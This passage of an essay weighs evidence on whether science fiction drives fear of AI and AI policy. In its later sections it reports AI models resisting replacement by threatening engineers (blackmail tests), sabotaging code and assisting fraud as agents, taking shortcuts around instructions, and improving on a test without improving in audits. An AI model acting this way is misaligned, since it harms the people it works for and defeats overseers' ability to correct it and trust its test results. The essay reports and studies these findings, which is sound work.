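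The researchers had also asked everyone in March for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the military computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in those films. People who mentioned fiction were not significantly more hostile to AI than others, but those who described AI as dangerous or out of control were.

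Fiction did seem to matter in combination with news and conversation about technology. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, regular viewers of science fiction had a predicted score of 2.89, against 2.30 for people who never watched it. They suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, made the friendly machines in films more believable and the murderous ones less so. By contrast, fans who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or co-workers had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for fans who never did.

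The researchers suggest that menacing machines make better topics of conversation than helpful ones, but they did not test this. The explanation fits Thierer's argument well, since he largely objects to what people bring up when they discuss policy. However, the combinations together explained only about one percentage point of the variation in opinion.

Science fiction fans also have mixed views of AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that these programs take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Perhaps fans have thought more about AI and so have more opinions, both for and against it.

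### What a correlation leaves open

Questioning the same people twice is better than questioning them once because researchers can see how each person's opinion changed. But the interval was six months, and Thierer is talking about half a century of films. If *2001* and *The Terminator* shaped people's opinions years ago, viewing will predict no further change in a panel that starts in March 2020, however large the original effect was.

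The comparison group is also a problem, because people who never watch science fiction have still seen the jokes, the headlines and the stock photographs of robots with red eyes. A Hungarian student told Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If that is common, comparing viewers with non-viewers will understate the films' effect, because the films influence both groups.

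In communication research, cultivation theory holds that long exposure to media gradually shapes people's picture of the world. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, apply it to AI that could match the full range of human abilities. They relate people's exposure to news and entertainment to their estimates of how AI will develop, and distinguish "cognitive and emotional pathways". The theory fits Thierer's claim better than a test of one frightening word does, but it doesn't solve the problem of establishing cause, because people choose what they watch.

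### Showing people the Terminator

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people see. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports one conducted within the Delaware survey of March 2020. Everyone read a neutral definition of AI. One group then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

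The researchers also varied the pictures. People saw either no picture, an Amazon smart speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, two friendly household robots, or a Terminator and the Skynet logo together with Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. This made sixteen combinations of text and picture. Afterwards everyone said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether, and the researchers averaged the answers on the same scale from 0 to 4.

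The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but the text had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read about social progress, 2.41 among those who read about Pandora's box, and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So the Pandora's box warning lowered support compared with the message about social progress, but the experiment doesn't show that it lowered support compared with no message.

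The pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the message that AI could end humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the speaker and the Siri logo with the hopeful message. Comparing the highest and lowest of sixteen groups exaggerates the difference somewhat. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if pictures reinforce text that agrees with them. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from the pictures without the text.

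This supports a weaker version of Thierer's argument, in which a menacing robot makes an existing warning more persuasive but has little effect on its own. It also suggests that ending a policy argument with a reference to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a habit he complains about, may be more effective than it appears. But even the most frightened group leaned slightly toward supporting AI.

The experiment may understate the effect of fiction because a still picture is a poor substitute for a film, or for a lifetime of watching them. The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested something closer to real fiction in three experiments published in 2018, which used material from dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*. Participants became more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not become less trusting of government. So dystopian fiction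 can change political attitudes, at least for a short time. But the villains in *The Hunger Games* are human rulers, and being more willing to rebel against tyrants is quite different from wanting Congress to license chatbots.

### What fiction makes easy to imagine

A similar argument in legal scholarship relies more heavily on social science than Thierer's does. According to this argument, decades of films about murderous computers encourage audiences to see AI negatively, and lawmakers should allow for this distortion before they adopt a pause, a moratorium or a licensing system. A moratorium could also be hard to lift, according to the same argument, because people tend to prefer the status quo.

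That last worry would be reasonable even if no one had seen *The Terminator*. The advice to allow for the distortion is harder to apply, because a lawmaker would need to know how large the distortion is, and the Delaware research doesn't even establish that watching science fiction makes people more hostile overall.

Vicsek and Pinter's study is more useful to Thierer's argument. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students first imagined a very bad future with AI and robots and then a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. Separately, they said what they expected to happen.

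The students found it easy to describe bad futures. One, asked for an example, answered "Like the Matrix!" and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their good futures were vague or modest, such as better healthcare, smart homes, and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight denied that it had influenced them, which is surprisingly few given the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influences other people more than oneself. Seven of those eight had brought up science fiction themselves.

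So fiction supplied the pictures, much as Thierer says, but the students mostly didn't believe them. They thought science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly, and they typically placed its disasters 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films so one-sided. By the second round of interviews, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that their findings challenge simple assumptions about "sci-fi-induced fear".

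Vicsek and Pinter's worry is almost the reverse of Thierer's. People who associate AI's dangers with a robot uprising in the distant future may feel little need to act on present dangers. If so, films could make regulation less likely. We can't tell from sixty students in one city how common this reaction is, and the gap may have less to do with science fiction than they suppose. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy offers little drama. Dante's *Inferno* also has more readers than his *Paradiso*, for reasons unrelated to Hollywood.

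### A president at the cinema

This evidence concerns the public, but a few officials make laws and orders, so frightening a president might affect policy more than frightening a million other viewers. On 30 October 2023, the day Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

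This is good evidence that a president watched a dystopian film while his staff were working on AI policy, and that one of his closest aides thought it made an impression on him. But Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is more than Reed had said.

The AP report, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), gives several other reasons for Biden's AI order. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups. Labour and civil rights organisations pressed the White House about harms that AI was already causing. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and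 had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

Most of the provisions that Boak and O'Brien list from the order have little to do with the Entity. They include guidance on labelling AI-generated material and measures on privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights. The requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government comes closest to the film, but the order built on commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Boak and O'Brien do report that Biden gave priority to labelling because of the false images and cloned voices he had seen and heard. He was particularly concerned that a scammer might phone an older person in the voice of someone they loved.

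## The machine that escapes control: when fiction points to a real risk

The Entity, the villain of the film Biden watched, is one of many fictional machines that turn on their makers. HAL 9000 kills most of its crew, and Skynet starts a nuclear war. Thierer presents this plot as absurd more often than any other. Surveys can measure whether such films frighten people, but not whether a real machine could escape control.

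### Films as evidence

A film's depiction of a risk is not evidence for or against it, because a screenwriter can make up anything. The plot of *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers fly into space to blow up an asteroid, is ridiculous, but asteroids do hit planets. Someone who learned about asteroids from the film has a true belief for a poor reason, and an astronomer could give them a better one. So even if Thierer proved that every worried voter got the worry from *The Terminator*, he would have shown only that those voters need a better reason, and he would still have to show that none exists.

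People who work on AI risk often dislike the films as much as Thierer does. Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people usually replied with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A storyteller has to choose one course of events, whereas a forecaster should spread belief over many possibilities. Stories also need conflict. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning, and nothing takes its place. That outcome may be more likely than heroes beating a robot army, but it would be dull to watch.

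Yudkowsky also puts the objection in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose a future as specific as *The Matrix*, with people kept in capsules, is one of 2^100 equally likely possibilities. After 98 bits of evidence, four remain, and it becomes reasonable to ask whether *The Matrix* is the right one. Someone who starts with that question has skipped nearly all the evidence needed to identify the right future. The numbers are only illustrative, but the point applies to any detailed scenario, including one in which everything turns out well.

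Yudkowsky thinks audiences treat the Terminator story like a historical precedent, as though its war had happened on another planet. He doesn't think they believe it literally, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet becomes self-aware. He once caught himself treating a novel as precedent. Someone had cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence that brain implants wouldn't increase intelligence much, and he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

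Much of this resembles Thierer's argument, but the two men have different complaints, which could both be correct. Thierer thinks the films make disaster look too likely, while Yudkowsky objects that they show a long war between fairly matched sides, when a far more intelligent machine might win at once.

### Malice and competence

Tegmark makes a related complaint in a Big Think interview, where he says that Hollywood makes people "worry about the wrong things". In a passage published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he argues that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, so a superintelligent machine would be better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs, and it would prevail if those goals conflicted. He suggests playing a good chess engine to experience this, since it will beat you every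 time even though it has no malice toward you.

A chess engine, however, can win only at chess, and its owner can switch it off. Tegmark's argument for catastrophe requires a machine that is competent at most of what people do, has goals that conflict with ours, and can't be switched off in time. Sceptics can dispute any of these conditions, but saying that machines aren't evil doesn't answer the argument. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticises the psychologist Steven Pinker for replying this way, insisting that no serious AI expert fears an "evil" superintelligence.

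Skynet may not be evil either. In March 2022, four months before Thierer's essay, the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022) pointed out in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that the films explain Skynet's attack as self-defence. In the first film, it sees "all people as a threat". In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. HAL turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. AI safety researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence. Machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because a machine that is off can't achieve anything. On this reading, the films illustrate Tegmark's worry quite well.

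Something like HAL's behaviour has also appeared in tests. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they could replace it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains such behaviour as a side effect of training a system to pursue goals competently and then giving it tools and knowledge of its situation. It also stresses that the tests were contrived, since researchers deliberately removed every ethical way out or told the model that shutdown was imminent. Anthropic had not seen such blackmail outside its experiments. These results make HAL's motive less far-fetched, but they don't show how often a model would act on it in ordinary use.

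According to skluug, we should take AI risk seriously because we may build machines more powerful than ourselves, and those machines may not share our goals. Most people can accept both claims, but together they show only that a catastrophe is possible. An engineer or official who thinks *The Terminator* is silly may also stop listening when the risk is compared to the film. skluug replies that denying the resemblance and then describing machines that kill everyone will only confuse people.

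Thierer didn't mention this essay, but his *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* contains a general reply to arguments like it. He says debates about such plots have no meaningful solution except "Stop the clock!" or "Ban it all!" This is a fair description of *Terminator 2*, whose heroes deal with the problem by blowing up the laboratory. But a government can watch a film without copying its heroes, as the US government did with *WarGames*, which is on Thierer's own list of gloomy titles.

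### *WarGames* and other warnings

In *WarGames*, a teenager with a modem breaks into a military computer, whose AI then nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release in 1983. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), he asked at a White House meeting a few days later whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later he got the answer: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

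The inquiry led to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government information systems, according to the Modern War Institute's summary of a West Point talk by the journalist Fred Kaplan. After hearings at which lawmakers watched clips from the film, Congress also passed an anti-hacking law that grew into today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is much better evidence that a film can influence policy than anything in Thierer's essay. But the measures addressed the film's teenage hacker rather than its AI. They protected government computers and punished intruders, and they didn't ban anything the computer industry wanted to sell.

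Reagan's missile defence project is a counterexample. New America also describes how a council led by the science fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven promoted a space-based missile shield. Reagan used language from the council's reports in his 1983 speech announcing the project, and barely consulted his own experts. The government spent billions of dollars and got very little missile defence. With *WarGames*, he asked whether the threat was real and someone spent a week finding out, and that check matters more than whether an idea came from a story.

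In his 1999 essay *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, the novelist David Brin makes a bolder claim for gloomy fiction. He thinks that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped to prevent the future it described by making millions of readers determined to resist Big Brother. He gives *Dr. Strangelove*, *On the Beach* and *Fail-Safe* similar credit for warning people about accidental nuclear war. But when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or it was never coming. Brin asks "who can doubt" that the nuclear films helped, but a historian could doubt it unless the films can be linked to a chain of events like the one that followed *WarGames*.

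*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blames the same three nuclear films for spreading the idea that uncontrolled science endangers humanity. Brin and CSIS disagree about whether the films did good, but both assume, as Thierer does, that the films had a large effect. The economics writer Noah Smith explains in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* why this assumption is so hard to check. Even a sudden change in censorship isn't a clean natural experiment, because it is partly a response to the public's values.

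Asteroids are a more modest case. In a podcast interview that skluug quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that asteroid preparedness was winning support from both American parties. A comet had also recently hit Jupiter, so the films were not the only influence. Ord doubts that advocates could repeat the success with other catastrophic risks.

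Fiction can also give people words to describe a danger. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner observes that history has few examples of a technology threatening everyone, so experts borrow from novels and films just as the public does. Ian Hogarth's article on "God-like AI", for instance, referred to *Jurassic Park*.

Researchers have taken a more technical term from HAL's story. In his 1982 novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke explained that contradictory instructions had trapped HAL in a "Hofstadter-Möbius loop". If the crew died, HAL would no longer have to lie to them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that developers create a similar conflict in chatbots. They reward a model for doing what users want, but also use hostile prompts to train it to suspect those users.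 The term describes a problem engineers can look for, but the analogy with HAL isn't evidence that chatbots have it.

A novel can also let readers face a choice before they have to make it. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* (Menadue, 2017) gives the example of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, a novel about cloned children whose organs will go to other people. Readers get to know the donors as people, so they can't think about the supply of organs without thinking about the children. *2001* does something similar for AI, on a smaller scale, when an astronaut has to disconnect the computer that runs his ship while it pleads with him to stop.

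Teresa Heffernan, in *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, warns that readers lose this benefit when they treat stories as predictions. The play *R.U.R.* was about factories turning people into machines, and readers who measure it against progress in robotics miss that. Her objection applies equally to Thierer, who faults films for being "not representative of reality", and to people who defend *The Terminator* as an accurate forecast.

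### The forecast of 2022

Thierer also dismissed the runaway machine on factual grounds. He wrote in July 2022 that most experts saw "no possibility of machines gaining human-equivalent knowledge any time soon", or perhaps ever. He quoted three sceptics. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote a popular guide to AI, ranked superintelligence far down the list of near-term worries. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks said that fears of runaway AI "aren't even remotely well grounded". Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, saw "an embarrassing gap" between what researchers had achieved and the futures they liked to describe. Thierer's forecast went further than Mitchell's ranking of worries or Larson's description of the field as it stood.

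The forecast now looks wrong, and the gap that embarrassed Larson has narrowed considerably. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) describes AI that billions of people use every day, and agents that can discover new mathematical results only a few years after chatbots became popular.

Storytellers didn't foresee such rapid progress from chatbots to mathematical discovery either. Yu scored well-known stories against what happened and found none from before 2017 that clearly described it. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* scored highest, mainly for describing the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI.

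Thierer could still say that machines don't match people at everything, since mathematics is only one part of human knowledge and computers can check a proof in a way they can't check a foreign policy. But he used the forecast to argue that the runaway machine had nothing to do with reality, and a machine can be hard to control without matching people at everything.

Researchers have also kept finding harmful behavior in tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail experiments, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the behavior of Anthropic's models has improved substantially since Claude Opus 4.5. However, when they trained a model on dilemmas much like those in the blackmail test, it behaved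 better in that test but no better in separate audits. A developer who relied on the test alone would have overestimated the model's safety.

None of this resembles Skynet's war on humanity, but it shows that although developers choose how to train a model, they can't yet choose everything it does afterwards. That counts against James Andrew Lewis's dismissal of the plot in CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* (2018), where he argued that people write algorithms and will decide what they do.

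Training may be part of the cause. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* suggests that it can accidentally encourage a model to find shortcuts around obstacles, even when that means ignoring some of its instructions. Such a model would be a milder version of Tegmark's competent machine with the wrong goal, though a shortcut in a test is far less serious than a takeover.

Thierer would now do better to cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes a different view. They expect AI to transform society, as electricity did, but they distinguish what it can do from how quickly people adopt it, and think slow changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. If they are right, society may have time for the trial and error that Thierer recommends, even if the machines become very capable. Their argument is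 strongest for uses that require a hospital or a company to reorganise first, which an AI agent doesn't need in order to sabotage code. Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for such failures by making society more resilient to them.

### What builders and models learn from stories

Lepore, whose criticism of dystopian novels Thierer had quoted, says in a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, that the people who build AI read the genre badly. Her main example comes from Chiang. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone, because people get in the way and their bodies contain useful minerals. Chiang said that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity or remorse. Lepore thinks technology executives have failed to recognise themselves as the robot in the story.

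She adds that there is no particular reason to expect real robots to act this way, except that the people who run such corporations are programming them. That is a large exception, since those corporations build the most powerful models. Even if executives modeled the paper-clip machine on their own companies, this would explain where the fear came from without showing that it was mistaken.

Lepore would like the executives to read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Chiang as well as Robert Heinlein and Asimov. She also admires a dystopia, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live in cells where a machine provides everything, until it breaks down and they die. She calls such stories "terrifyingly prescient". Smith has a kinder view of the executives' reading. He thinks they plainly want to build something like R2-D2 and avoid HAL and Skynet.

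Stories may also affect AI models directly, which the 2022 essay did not consider. Developers train these models on text that includes tales of murderous machines, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models from scratch and asking them to choose between safe and harmful actions. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The figure was 31% after the researchers removed most discussion of AI, 51% when they added texts about AI behaving badly, and 9% when they added texts about AI behaving well. These texts included news and research papers as well as fiction, and on a second set of questions the added bad examples made no difference. After the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, the model with the bad examples did better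 than the ordinary one. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI, and fell back on this in situations that its safety training didn't cover. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. But good stories could help even if bad ones had not caused the problem. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project explain why they are not too concerned in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Ed Finn, who co-edited Project Hieroglyph's book of hopeful stories for people, is more troubled by the frightening stories in the training data, and in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) argues for giving models better ones.
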